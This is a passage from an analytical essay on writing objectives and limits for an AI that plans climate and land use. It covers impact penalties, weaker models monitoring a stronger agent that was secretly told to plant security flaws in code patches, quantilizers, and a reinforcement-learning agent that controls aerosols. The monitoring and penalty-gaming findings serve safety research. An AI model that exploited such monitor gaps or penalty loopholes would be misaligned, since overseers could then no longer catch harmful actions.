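| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Modest wind programme | 30 | 5 |
| Continent-wide energy crops | 100 | 10 |

Above λ = 10, the AI does nothing. Just below 10, it plants the energy crops, while the wind programme still scores about −20. No value of λ makes the wind programme the best plan, because the crops earn more reward for each unit of harm. With a limit of 5 on harm, the AI chooses the wind programme. Weitzman mentions this exception in a footnote, where he says there may be no price that produces the desired amount when returns increase with scale.

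Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend capping the task reward, so that no gain is large enough to justify a large impact. With a cap of 30, the AI would choose the wind programme at any λ between 0 and 6. But they suspect that often no safe setting exists. If people can see that the AI has done anything, as they almost certainly could with an AI that managed emissions, the news alone might affect economic policy or the development of AI, and the penalty would count those effects too.

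### Adjusting the weight during operation

Overman and Bayati change λ while the AI is running, in their version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses weaker AI models as overseers. They call the method Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). The penalty measures how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default action. After every action, the system updates the weight:

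**new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).**

In the simplest version, the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. The designer chooses α, the tolerated rate of harm, and η, the size of the adjustment. If α is 5 per cent and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. λ therefore holds steady when one action in twenty does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions, the share that did harm is at most

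α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1] / n,

where λ_safe is a weight high enough to make the AI always choose the default. If λ starts at 0 and λ_safe is 3, the second term is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and about 1 point after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the AI faces. It does require a default action that never does harm, and overseers whose scores for every other action differ at least slightly from their scores for the default. Somebody also has to observe each loss correctly and at once.

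Overman and Bayati extend the proof to losses that appear up to D steps late, which adds D/n to the bound. This term is small for software but large for land. Suppose an AI with the same settings makes one major land decision a year, and the harm takes up to 30 years to appear. After a century, the guarantee would still allow 46 per cent of its decisions to be harmful.

The main experiment used 300 real software bugs. For each bug, an AI agent wrote a quick patch, a medium one and a thorough one, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch, seeing only four random files from the rest of the code.

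| Rule | Flawed patches used | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets but gave up much of the benefit of the thorough patches. It also coped well when the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a 5 per cent target, CCO let through 6.1 per cent, while a rival method based on majority votes let through 18.2 per cent.

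Another test compared CCO with AUP at a fixed λ, in a grid world where wildlife is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs, CCO did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati defend the winter result by pointing out that the agent explored nearly twice as much ground. However, the result also shows that the method lets an agent use up whatever harm it is allowed. Harmless actions keep lowering λ, so an AI that gains from doing harm will eventually do some. The method also doesn't distinguish well between frequent small harms and a single disaster. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which are a large part of the worry about planetary plans.

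### Planetary boundaries

In 2009, a group of Earth scientists led by Johan Rockström identified nine processes that keep the Earth stable, including the climate, fresh water and the flow of nutrients, and proposed limits for them called "planetary boundaries". The limit for land is measured by forest area. PreventionWeb's *Planetary boundaries* gives the limit as 75 per cent of the original forest and the amount remaining as about 60 per cent.

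The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's annual *Planetary Health Check* (PIK, 2026) reports that people have now breached seven of the nine planetary boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that four are in the high-risk zone: climate, the living world, nutrient flows and synthetic substances. Land, fresh water and ocean acidity are at increasing risk. Only the remaining two, the ozone layer and airborne particles, have improved over the past decade, according to *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026).

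These limits would help restrain an AI that planned to grow energy crops, which use land, water and fertilizer. But an AI told to stay within all nine boundaries would have no permissible plan, because the world is already outside seven of them. A designer could instead forbid any plan that pushes the world further past a boundary it has already crossed. That would rule out a solar farm that required clearing a small wood, however much CO2 the farm saved.

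A global limit can also hide local harm, since the worldwide figure for airborne particles can look safe while some regions are badly polluted. An optimizer may also use everything a limit allows, as the energy models with a cap on biomass did. The ozone layer shows that limits can work, but Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) credits its recovery to a government ban on the chemicals that were destroying it, which is more specific than a planetary threshold.

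Critics object that the boundaries are partly value judgements. The boundary for CO2 is 350 parts per million, and the high-risk line is 450. Scientists can estimate how the danger grows between the two, but where to stop depends on how much risk people will accept. Noel Castree, a geographer, argues that "safe operating space", the framework's term for the zone within the boundaries, is clearly a normative idea presented as an inference from facts. According to Utrecht University's summary, *Critical review of the planetary-boundary approach*, Biermann and Kim (2020) fear in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* that experts would decide how much room humankind has, and that talk of global limits is unjust if it ignores colonialism and overconsumption in rich countries.

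This objection is right, but it also applies to prices, since choosing a discount rate requires a judgement about future people. The danger with an AI is that people may no longer see the judgement, because a solver handles 350 the same way it would handle a physical constant. Whoever enters the number should therefore also record who chose it and what risk they accepted.

### Stopping short of the optimum

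A designer can also limit how hard the AI optimizes. Scores often change little near their peak, as in the DICE model, so giving up a small part of the score can prevent a lot of harm. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) defines the near-optimal designs for an energy system as all the workable ones that cost no more than

(1 + ε) × the minimum cost,

where ε is the extra cost people will accept, such as 0.05 for 5 per cent.

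*Supply-side options to reduce land requirements of fully renewable electricity in Europe* (Tröndle, 2020) compared 286 mixes of wind and solar power. The cheapest system used about 97,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Portugal, although farmers could still use the land between the wind turbines. Halving the land requirement raised the cost by 5 per cent when wind power was moved offshore, and by 10 per cent when solar panels replaced wind turbines.

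The amount of transmission a renewable system needs is flexible too. In *Trade-Offs between Geographic Scale, Cost, and Infrastructure Requirements for Fully Renewable Electricity*, Tröndle, Lilliestam and colleagues (2020) found that countries or even smaller regions could supply their own electricity for at most 20 per cent more than the cheapest continental system would cost. If they exchanged electricity only to balance fluctuations, the grid could stay about the size it is today, though with more capacity across borders.

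To find such a system, an AI would first calculate the minimum cost, then search for the plan that uses the least land while costing at most 5 per cent more. This method protects only what the designer specifies. For example, Tröndle counts offshore wind as using no land, but offshore turbines can harm seabirds. *Seabird-Aware Multi-Objective Offshore Wind Capacity Allocation* (2026), a study of the Gippsland coast in Australia, found that among efficient plans of similar capacity, the worst for seabirds posed 2 to 4.5 times as much risk to them as the best.

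Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimization without requiring a list of harms. A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary plans, such as those human planners might produce, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If 1 ordinary plan in 10,000 would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one from the top 5 per cent is at most 1 in 500, even if every catastrophic plan ranks that high. An AI that always took the top plan might pick a catastrophic one every time.

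The protection weakens with repetition. Over 500 independent decisions at that level of risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. A quantilizer's choices also share the faults of the ordinary plans it draws from. If most planners overlook the people who farm without legal title, most of the plans it chooses will too. And if only one ordinary plan in a million would stop global warming, nearly all of the top 5 per cent will fail to do so.

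### Harm that cannot be undone

If harm is irreversible, waiting for better information has a value of its own, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose an AI can drain a wetland now or later, and draining it is permanent. Energy crops on the site would be worth 10 points in each of two periods. The intact wetland is worth 8 points in the first period and either 0 or 18 in the second, with equal chances. Ecologists will learn which before the second period begins.

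| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait, then decide using what ecologists learn | 8 | 14 | 22 |

The 14 is the average of 10, from draining a wetland that turns out to be worthless, and 18, from keeping one that turns out to be valuable. An AI that compared only the average values would drain the wetland at once, because 20 is more than 18. The chance to learn before deciding adds 4 points, a gain economists call option value (or quasi-option value). The AI should subtract those 4 points from the value of draining now, even if it has no dislike of risk.

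Option value doesn't always justify waiting, because emissions continue during a delay and can also do permanent harm. If the delay in this example caused 3 points of extra climate damage, waiting would be worth 19, and draining the wetland would be the better choice. The calculation also assumes that ecologists will study the wetland. If nobody does, waiting is worth 18.

### Choosing a price, a limit or a veto

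A veto is a limit that the AI can't exceed, whatever the benefit. The choice of rule depends mainly on how the harm grows and whether anyone can repair it.

| Rule | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Each extra unit does about the same harm, and people can estimate that harm reasonably well | CO2 from building a wind farm |
| Limit | Harm rises steeply past some level, and people can measure it in time to stop | Water taken from a river |
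| Veto | The harm is permanent and grave, or would appear too late for anyone to correct | Destroying a species' last habitat |

A designer can combine prices and limits, for example by charging for every litre of river water and capping the total used. Weitzman notes that a price with upper and lower limits on quantity does better in expectation than either a price or a fixed quantity alone, since each of those is a special case of the combination. For permanent harms not serious enough to veto, the price should include option value.

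Too many limits can rule out every option. *Balancing Act* (2025), a study of Norway's electricity, found room for 580 gigawatts of onshore wind under the loosest land-use rules. With all the restrictions to protect nature, wildlife, the indigenous Sámi people and neighbours in force, there was room for less than 4 gigawatts. Each restriction may be reasonable, but together they come close to a ban. The designer should have the AI report the shadow price of every limit, so that people can see what they lose by keeping each one and decide whether to loosen it. The AI should not be able to loosen limits itself.

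## Worked case: an AI told to cool the planet

An AI scored on average global temperature would soon choose stratospheric aerosols, because no other method cools the planet so cheaply. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion a year for a full-scale programme, while cutting emissions costs around $1 trillion a year. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5 °C over the next two years. But aerosols leave some effects of CO2 in place, overcorrect others and add new ones, and average temperature doesn't measure these effects.

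### What aerosols do and do not offset

CO2 traps heat everywhere and all year, but aerosols can reflect sunlight only where and when the sun shines. An even layer of particles therefore tends to cool the tropics too much and the poles too little. Even when temperature returns to normal, rainfall ends up below normal because less sunlight reaches the surface to drive evaporation.

*Expanding the Design Space of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering to Include Precipitation-Based Objectives* (Lee, MacMartin and colleagues, 2020) measures this conflict in a detailed climate model. It expresses the amount of aerosol as optical depth, a measure of how strongly a layer dims light. For each degree of warming, restoring the global temperature takes an optical depth of about 0.15, but restoring global rainfall takes only about 0.10, so no single amount does both.

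They then simulated two programmes from 2060 to 2095 under a very high emissions pathway. In each, a feedback controller checked the climate once a year and adjusted the injections at four latitudes. They set one controller to return global temperature to its 2010–2030 level, and the other to do the same for global rainfall. They also set both to keep the tropical rain belt in place and restore the Arctic's September sea ice.

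| Late-century difference from 2010–2030 | No aerosols | Temperature controlled | Rainfall controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | +4.05 °C | +0.10 °C | +1.16 °C |
| Global rainfall (mm a day) | +0.24 | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Arctic sea ice in September | None left | 0.7 million km² too much | 1.7 million km² too little |

Controlling temperature turned an increase in rainfall into a decrease, while controlling rainfall left more than a degree of warming. An earlier programme that controlled only temperature patterns had dried northern India. Both new programmes made that region wetter but dried the Amazon more than the earlier one had.

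The particles also deplete the ozone layer, and they eventually sink to the ground as air pollution and acid rain. *Optimal Climate Policy in 3D* (Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith, 2021) cites an estimate that a layer reflecting 2 watts per square metre would cause about 11,000 extra deaths a year as the particles came down. The study behind that estimate found that deaths fell overall when indirect effects were included, so it is uncertain whether the particles would raise or lower total deaths.

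Cooling the planet with aerosols does not stop the ocean from becoming more acidic, because seawater keeps absorbing CO2 as long as the gas builds up in the air. *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, 2024) calls solar geoengineering at best an imperfect substitute for cutting CO2.

### Termination shock

Aerosols fall out of the stratosphere within one to two years, while CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so somebody has to keep replacing the particles for as long as CO2 remains high. Hartzmark and Shue call the warming that the aerosols mask "ecological debt". If the replacement stops, that warming occurs rapidly, which is known as a termination shock.

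A simple energy-balance equation shows why the warming would return so fast. If T is the temperature above its present level,

C × dT/dt = F − G − b × T.

F is the extra heat that added greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre, and G is the extra sunlight that aerosols reflect. b × T is the additional heat that a warmer planet radiates to space. C is the heat capacity of the climate, mostly that of the upper ocean, and a larger C makes the temperature change more slowly.

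With F = 3.6, roughly the effect of doubling CO2, and illustrative values of b = 1.2 and C = 8, aerosols that reflect 3.6 watts hold the temperature steady. If they vanish, G drops to zero and the planet begins to warm by 3.6 ÷ 8 = 0.45 °C a year. It warms by 1.6 °C in five years and 2.3 °C in ten, on the way to 3 °C. Greenhouse gases now warm the planet by roughly 0.25 °C a decade, so the first year would bring nearly two decades' worth of warming. The speed depends on all the warming the aerosols were offsetting, not on that year's emissions. It therefore increases for as long as people keep emitting and using aerosols to offset the warming.

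Detailed models give similar speeds. *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from 0.13 to 0.76 °C a year, with most of the hidden warming returning within five to eight years. *Sudden geoengineering termination could cause a huge warming spike* (Schultz, 2013) describes a modelling study in which half a century of warming arrived in a few years. Farmers, forests and coral reefs would have far less time to adjust than if nobody had used aerosols.

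### An agent that learned to control aerosols

The feedback controllers used in geoengineering research need much manual design, and nobody has used one to manage more than three climate goals at once. In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) instead had an AI agent learn by trial and error inside a climate model. Their experiment resembles the case of an AI told to cool the planet, although it took place entirely in simulation.

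The team abruptly doubled CO2 in the model, from 390 to 780 parts per million. Without aerosols, the simulated world warmed by 2.67 °C in 30 years. Each month the agent, a neural network, received maps of how far temperature and water differed from the present-day climate. Water was measured as precipitation minus evaporation, which is roughly what remains for rivers and soils. The agent then set the aerosol level in seven bands of latitude.

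The monthly reward was

r = −√[(temperature error ÷ T₀)² + (water error ÷ W₀)²].

Each error is the absolute difference from the present-day climate, averaged across all latitudes. T₀ and W₀ are the same errors in the doubled-CO2 world without aerosols, where the monthly reward is therefore about −1.4. The total reward is the sum over 360 months.

An untrained agent chose aerosol levels at random and scored −400. After 34 training runs of 30 years each, the agent scored −99, an average of about −0.28 a month. The best policy that kept aerosols constant in time and place scored −124. The trained agent put more aerosol over the inner tropics and the high latitudes, and it controlled temperature and water better than the constant policy did. An earlier study with the same model had optimized temperature and water separately and found no pattern that controlled water much better than a constant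 layer.

In a second task, the agent could start only after the world had warmed by 1.5 °C, about five years after the doubling. It began with nearly 4.5 units of aerosol (one unit is 10⁻⁵ kg per square metre) and reduced this to about 3 within ten years. The energy-balance equation explains this choice. With the illustrative values above, aerosols that exactly offset the CO2 would still leave 0.75 °C of the warming after 4.6 years. A layer 50% stronger would return the temperature to its target in that time. The agent learned a strategy that allowed for the oceans storing heat, though nobody had told it that they do.

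The same strategy would be dangerous outside a simulation. Quan and colleagues point out that starting a programme in an emergency creates an incentive to begin with very large amounts, just when people would want to start small and test the technology. Nothing in the reward favoured caution, and every month away from the target climate lowered the agent's score, so the agent rushed even though its reward had no discounting.

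A third task rewarded the agent only for tropical temperatures, so rainfall and the rest of the world did not count. A group of hot countries might choose such an objective. The agent again used a heavy dose at first and less later, and it did much better than a constant layer, though there was still room for improvement.

### What the reward omitted

The agent left the tropics too cool and the poles too warm. The constant policy did the same, so this partly reflects the physics, but the reward also allowed it. The reward treated a degree too cold the same as a degree too warm. It also weighted errors by area, so errors poleward of 60 degrees counted for little because those regions cover only about 13 per cent of the Earth.

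The reward also gave the agent an unintended incentive to make the climate steadier than it would naturally be, because the present-day climate varies from year to year and each departure from the long-term average lowers the score. Quan and colleagues foresaw this and scored the agent on five-year averages. That prevented large changes, but in the first task the agent still scored slightly better than the present-day climate scores against its own average, which means that it slightly suppressed natural variability.

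Averaging hid other changes. The reward used the mean for each circle of latitude, so if Mexico became wetter and India became drier by the same amount, the two could cancel out. In the five-year averages, a wetter winter could likewise offset a weaker monsoon. A dry spot over the ocean counted as much as one over farmland. The reward had no terms for ozone, ocean acidity, air pollution, sea ice or the cost of the aerosols, and it did not penalize the agent for making the world dependent on them. Each run ended after 30 years, so the agent never encountered the effects of stopping the programme.

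The model was also much simpler than the real climate, with a coarse grid and an ocean without currents. Its aerosols stayed where the agent put them, whereas real particles would drift and clump. A real operator would control injections from particular places, not the concentration in a whole band. Quan and colleagues trained and tested the agent on the same CO2 scenario and compared it only with constant layers, so the results don't show that it would outperform a well-designed feedback controller. They estimate that training in a state-of-the-art climate model might take two months on 2,000 processors, which a government or a large company could easily afford.

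### Averages, worst cases and priorities

Six years earlier, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, had proposed a reward that would not let one region's gain cancel another's loss:

r = −max over all places of [α_P × |change in rainfall| + α_T × |change in temperature|].

This reward depends only on the error in the worst-hit region. Suppose one plan leaves one region with an error of 5 and the other ninety-nine with an error of 1, while a second plan leaves all hundred with an error of 4. The second plan scores better because its maximum error is 4 rather than 5, even though its average error is 4 rather than 1.04 and ninety-nine regions are much worse off. An AI with this reward could also let conditions everywhere deteriorate to the level of the worst-hit region without lowering its score.

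Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested adding weights for population and local resilience. They wanted the agent to control 73 bands of latitude with ten possible levels in each, which gives 10⁷³ combinations. Because one simulated year took about 15 hours on a single processor, they planned to train the agent on a fast neural-network imitation of the climate model and check the results in the original. The check would be essential because an optimizer can exploit errors in the imitation. The paper is a proposal, and they reported no trained agent.

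Lee's controllers ranked their goals rather than using an average or a maximum. They dealt with temperature or rainfall first, then the rain belt, and then sea ice with whatever freedom remained. Sea ice missed its target in both programmes because it came last. A ranking at least lets people see which goal will be sacrificed. Lee and colleagues also refused to combine their results into a single score, because that would require a subjective judgement about how much each goal matters.

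Quan's agent needed a single score to learn from, so its designers had to make that judgement. They divided each error by its value under doubled CO2, which made removing all of the temperature change worth as much as removing all of the water change. That is a reasonable default for a first experiment, but a farmer in a dry country might put water first. Although the formula has no λ, the division determines how much a degree of temperature change counts relative to a change in rainfall, as a penalty weight would.

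### How cost-benefit models use geoengineering

Unlike Quan's agent, cost-benefit integrated assessment models (IAMs) can choose between aerosols and emissions cuts. Belaia and colleagues added solar geoengineering and carbon removal to the 2016 version of DICE. Belaia's coauthors include David Keith, a leading advocate of solar geoengineering research.

They treat the effect of CO2 on many local climates as an arrow, and the effect of aerosols as a second arrow that points almost the opposite way. If θ is the angle by which the second arrow misses, and g is the share of the CO2 effect that the aerosols offset, then

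remaining climate damage = 1 + g² − 2g × cos θ.

With no aerosols (g = 0), all the damage remains. At θ = 30°, the best choice is to offset 87 per cent of the effect, which leaves a quarter of the damage. Offsetting the whole effect leaves 27 per cent. At θ = 10°, the best choice leaves only 3 per cent. Belaia and colleagues used 30° as a cautious value and 10° as one closer to model results for temperature. They also charged about $130 billion a year for each watt per square metre of reflected sunlight, to cover health effects, ozone loss and running costs.

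| Version of the model | Peak emissions (CO2 a year) | Net zero | Peak aerosol effect | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aerosols | 40 billion tonnes | 2100 | 0 | 3.6 °C |
| 30° mismatch | 45 billion tonnes | 2126 | 4 W/m² | 1.5 °C |
| 30° mismatch, side effects cost double | 43 billion tonnes | 2116 | 3.3 W/m² | 1.8 °C |
| 10° mismatch | 59 billion tonnes | 2199 | 7.5 W/m² | 1.0 °C |

In the cautious version, using aerosols alongside emissions cuts reduced the cuts made between 2020 and 2050 by 26 per cent. The better the aerosols work, the longer emissions continue in the model. Belaia and colleagues regard this delay as a benefit because total welfare rises. Using a separate model, Moreno-Cruz, Wagner and Keith (2018) also found that geoengineering led to higher emissions but lower temperatures.

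This conclusion depends on which harms the model includes. It has no term for ocean acidity, so it leaves out the added harm from the extra century of emissions in the last row. It includes the risk of interruption only as the cost of backup equipment. With the illustrative values above, losing an aerosol layer of 7.5 watts would initially warm the planet by more than 0.9 °C a year. The version of the model in which aerosols work best therefore also has the largest termination shock.

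A small aerosol programme would displace less of the effort to cut emissions and remove carbon. When Belaia and colleagues set a 2 °C limit and capped aerosol cooling at 1 watt per square metre, total policy costs fell by 43 per cent, while emissions cuts and carbon removal fell by only 14 per cent. *A Multi-control Climate Policy Process for a Designated Decision Maker* reports that at high discount rates, greenhouse gases build up quickly and future generations have to use solar geoengineering. Meier and Traeger (2026) warn in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences* that models without uncertainty tend to show major benefits from geoengineering, but that their results are highly sensitive to the damages they assume.

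### Adding the risk of termination

Economists have disagreed for more than a decade about how much the risk of termination changes this result. Bickel and Agrawal (2013), in *Reexamining the Economics of Aerosol Geoengineering*, replied to an earlier analysis in which aerosols completely replaced emissions cuts. That plan failed a cost-benefit test under a wide range of assumptions about the chance of abandonment and the harm from the aerosols. Bickel and Agrawal changed the conditions for using geoengineering and found that it might pass in many of the same cases. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether aerosols would replace emissions cuts or add to them.

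Estrada and colleagues made damage depend on the speed of warming as well as its level:

damage = α₁ × T² + ω × α₂ × T⁴.

The first term is ordinary climate damage. The second covers a catastrophe, whose probability, ω, rises with the speed of warming and never falls. ω reaches 50 per cent when the planet warms by 0.12 °C a year, eight times the assumed safe rate. A catastrophe at 3 °C of warming costs a quarter of world output.

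They applied this to a programme that began in 2020 while emissions followed a very high path. If the programme never failed, it reduced the present value of climate damage by 55 per cent. If it ended in 2030 and the hidden warming returned over eight years, the damage was 15 per cent higher than if nobody had used aerosols. If it ended in 2050, the damage was more than four times as high, even though the warming returned more slowly, over 15 years. In both cases, the temperature returned to the path it would have followed without aerosols, and the extra damage came from the speed of the warming.

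A yearly failure risk of 0.5 per cent adds up to almost 40 per cent over a century, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 64 per cent. Without emissions cuts, the programme was worthwhile only if the yearly risk stayed below about 0.5 per cent, although a 20-year phase-out raised the tolerable risk to 4.5 per cent. Expected losses were greatest at a yearly risk of about 3 per cent, because riskier programmes tend to fail before they have masked much warming. When strong emissions cuts began in 2030, the programme was worthwhile under most assumptions, except when the warming returned in less than five years.

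Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia University, said the study's contribution is to show that solar geoengineering "is riskier than it looks at first glance", as Luhn reports in *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*. The exact figures deserve much less confidence, because Estrada and colleagues describe them as illustrative and base their estimate of catastrophic loss partly on the Kotz study of economic damages, which *Nature* had retracted a month earlier. But they tested losses from 10 to 50 per cent of output, and abrupt termination remained very costly under most assumptions when nobody cut emissions.

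Hartzmark and Shue reached a more favourable result for geoengineering. They assumed a 0.5 per cent risk each year that the programme would end and could not be restarted, permanently lowering productivity by up to 12.5 per cent at 800 parts per million of CO2. People were still better off with geoengineering in the main case and under a range of other assumptions. Geoengineering lowered today's optimal carbon price by only about 3.4 per cent.

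The two studies differ mainly in the size of the catastrophe and the chance of a technological rescue. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, 800 parts per million corresponds to about 3.5 °C of hidden and visible warming combined. At that temperature, Estrada's formula puts the loss from a catastrophe at about 45 per cent of output, over three times the loss in Hartzmark and Shue's model. Hartzmark and Shue also assume that cheap fusion power or carbon removal can arrive at any time, often before anyone starts using aerosols. Their ranking can reverse if termination is very likely and causes substantial losses at moderate CO2 levels.

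Termination risk also changes what an optimizer does with carbon. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, once the CO2 concentration is high enough, each further tonne does more harm with geoengineering than without it, because it makes a possible termination shock worse. An AI that accounted for this risk would still use aerosols to delay some emissions cuts, but would have a growing reason to remove CO2. That incentive may come late, because once aerosols are in use in the model, they hold back research on carbon removal until CO2 reaches 706 parts per million, compared with 427 in the starting year.

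### Writing the AI's objective

An AI scored on average temperature gets as much credit for hiding warming with aerosols as for preventing it. A designer could instead score the AI on how warm the world would be if the aerosols stopped. Only lower greenhouse gas levels can improve that score. The designer could then allow aerosols separately, up to a set limit.

The boundary should include rainfall by region and season, ozone, deaths from falling particles, and the concentration of CO2. Quan's reward left out CO2 concentration, as did the one used by Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold. Including it would cover two omissions, ocean acidity and the warming that would return in a termination shock, because it largely determines both.

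Choosing the baseline is hardest, because doing nothing becomes dangerous once the aerosols are in place. Suppose aerosols have fully offset a doubling of CO2 for decades and the AI then stops releasing them. The table uses the energy-balance equation, with the same illustrative values as before, to compare the result with the inaction baseline, in which the AI never acted.

| Years after stopping | Actual warming | Warming in the inaction baseline | Deviation |
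|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| 5 | 1.6 °C | 3 °C | 1.4 °C |
| 10 | 2.3 °C | 3 °C | 0.7 °C |
| 20 | 2.9 °C | 3 °C | 0.1 °C |

The deviation shrinks as the shock unfolds, so the impact penalty counts the shock as a return to normal. The AI's deviation adds up to 60 degree-years if it carries on for another 20 years, but only about 19 if it stops. A designer who raised the penalty weight λ to make the AI more cautious would push it towards stopping abruptly.

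The stepwise inaction baseline has a similar flaw. Stopping is the same as skipping the latest action, so the penalty for stopping is always zero. Continuing for another year delays the shock by a year, which in this example changes the temperature by at most about 0.4 °C. So the AI could build up decades of dependence without a large penalty in any year, then stop with no penalty.

With a starting-state baseline, the AI would be penalized for stopping the injections, because the temperature would leave its initial level. Quan's agent in effect had such a baseline, since its target was the present-day climate, and it was rewarded for suppressing natural variability. A better baseline would be a safe default policy, such as reducing the aerosols slowly while emissions fall. Both an abrupt stop and a large increase would then count as deviations. People would have to write this default before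 the first injection and keep it up to date, because the safe rate of reduction depends on how much warming the aerosols are offsetting.

The deviation measure needs to include the rate of warming, because Estrada's results show that two worlds can reach the same temperature with very different amounts of damage. A measure that compares only temperatures would score them the same. The measure also needs to compare rainfall by place and season, and to report the average and the worst case separately.

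The simplest way to set the weight would be to penalize the amount of aerosol. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) suggests penalizing the "control effort", which here means the injections. This would discourage heavy early doses like those Quan's agent used. But a fixed penalty per tonne would not reflect the danger of stopping the injections, which grows with the amount of warming the aerosol is masking.

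A limit suits that danger better. Kosugi, in *Fail-safe solar radiation management geoengineering*, proposes that any plan keep total warming below 2 °C and the rate of warming below 0.2 °C a decade, no matter when the aerosols stop. In the example, if nothing else is warming the planet, stopping aerosols that hide about a quarter of a degree of warming would cause a rise of 0.2 °C over the next ten years. That quarter of a degree is close to the smallest programme Estrada and colleagues tested, 0.3 °C of cooling, which reduced risk under most of their assumptions in every emissions scenario.

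An AI that took over a much larger programme could not meet this limit at first, so it would need a separate rule for winding the programme down. At 0.2 °C a decade, phasing out aerosols that offset 2 °C of warming would take a century, or less if people removed enough CO2.

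## Deciding who may accept the side effects

An AI can use a limit on termination shock to work out how large an aerosol programme can safely be, but not whether anyone has the right to start one. Suppose aerosols would save harvests in one country and weaken the monsoon in another. A designer can weight the two effects and add them up, but each country would choose different weights, and no calculation can show whose are right. Within a country, courts, elections and compensation usually deal with such disputes. Disputes over solar geoengineering are harder to resolve because no country can opt out and no institution has the authority to decide for everyone.

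### The free-driver problem

Countries tend to cut emissions too little because each pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Economists call this free riding. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes the opposite problem. Aerosols are so cheap that one frightened country could pay for a whole programme, and every other country would have to live with the result. Weitzman calls such a country a "free driver".

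If each country acts alone and the others can't easily reverse the cooling,

**actual cooling = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),**

where xᵢ is the amount of cooling that country i prefers. The country that wants the most sets the level for all.

To judge that outcome, Weitzman gives each person a loss of w for every unit of cooling beyond what they want and 1 − w for every unit they want but don't get. (He writes w as λ, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) He expects too much geoengineering to be more dangerous than too little, and proposes w = 3/4, which makes an excess count three times as much as an equal shortfall.

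In an invented world of 100 people, the 22 in country A want no aerosols, the 48 in country B want 0.5 °C of cooling, and the 30 in country C want 1.5 °C. Each person loses 3 points for every half degree of cooling above what they want and 1 point for every half degree below it.

| Cooling | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 | 90 | 138 |
| 0.5 °C | 66 | 0 | 60 | 126 |
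| 1.5 °C | 198 | 288 | 0 | 486 |

Acting alone, C would cool the planet by 1.5 °C, and the total loss would be more than three times as large as with no aerosols. The total loss is lowest at 0.5 °C of cooling.

Weitzman proves that voting can reach this level. Raising the amount of cooling requires at least a share w of the votes, and lowering it requires at least 1 − w. At w = 3/4, B and C together have 78 votes, enough to raise cooling from zero to 0.5 °C. Only C's 30 people would vote for more cooling, and A's 22 votes fall short of the 25 needed to return to zero.

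The voting rule also gives nobody a reason to lie. If an AI instead averaged what people asked for, honest answers would produce 0.69 °C, but C could raise the average to the 1.5 °C it really wants by claiming to want 4.2 °C. Under the voting rule, the same lie would not change the result.

However, the result depends on w, which Weitzman admits he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". He suggests that a more cautious person might prefer 4/5. The 78 votes of B and C would then not be enough, and the world would use no aerosols. Countries A and B would therefore carry their dispute about cooling into the choice of w, with A arguing for 4/5 and B for 3/4. Weitzman would like countries to settle w at a constitutional convention, long before any of them is ready to act.

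He calls his proposal naive and can't adequately explain why a country able to act alone would accept the vote. The proof also assumes that everyone suffers equally from each degree of error, although half a degree too much might mean famine in one country and a cool summer in another. The model doesn't include time, so it leaves out termination shock. A quarter of the voters could end a large programme overnight, so the rule would need to limit how fast the cooling may change.

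Few countries could be free drivers in practice. According to the Salata Institute's *New paper*, a research summary from Harvard, only the United States and China could carry out a large programme over the objections of other nations. In the study it summarizes, *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) expect the likelihood of such a programme to depend strongly on how far those two agree. If that is right, two governments could still set the level for everyone else, though a small country facing floods or crop failure could not set it alone.

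### The case for non-use

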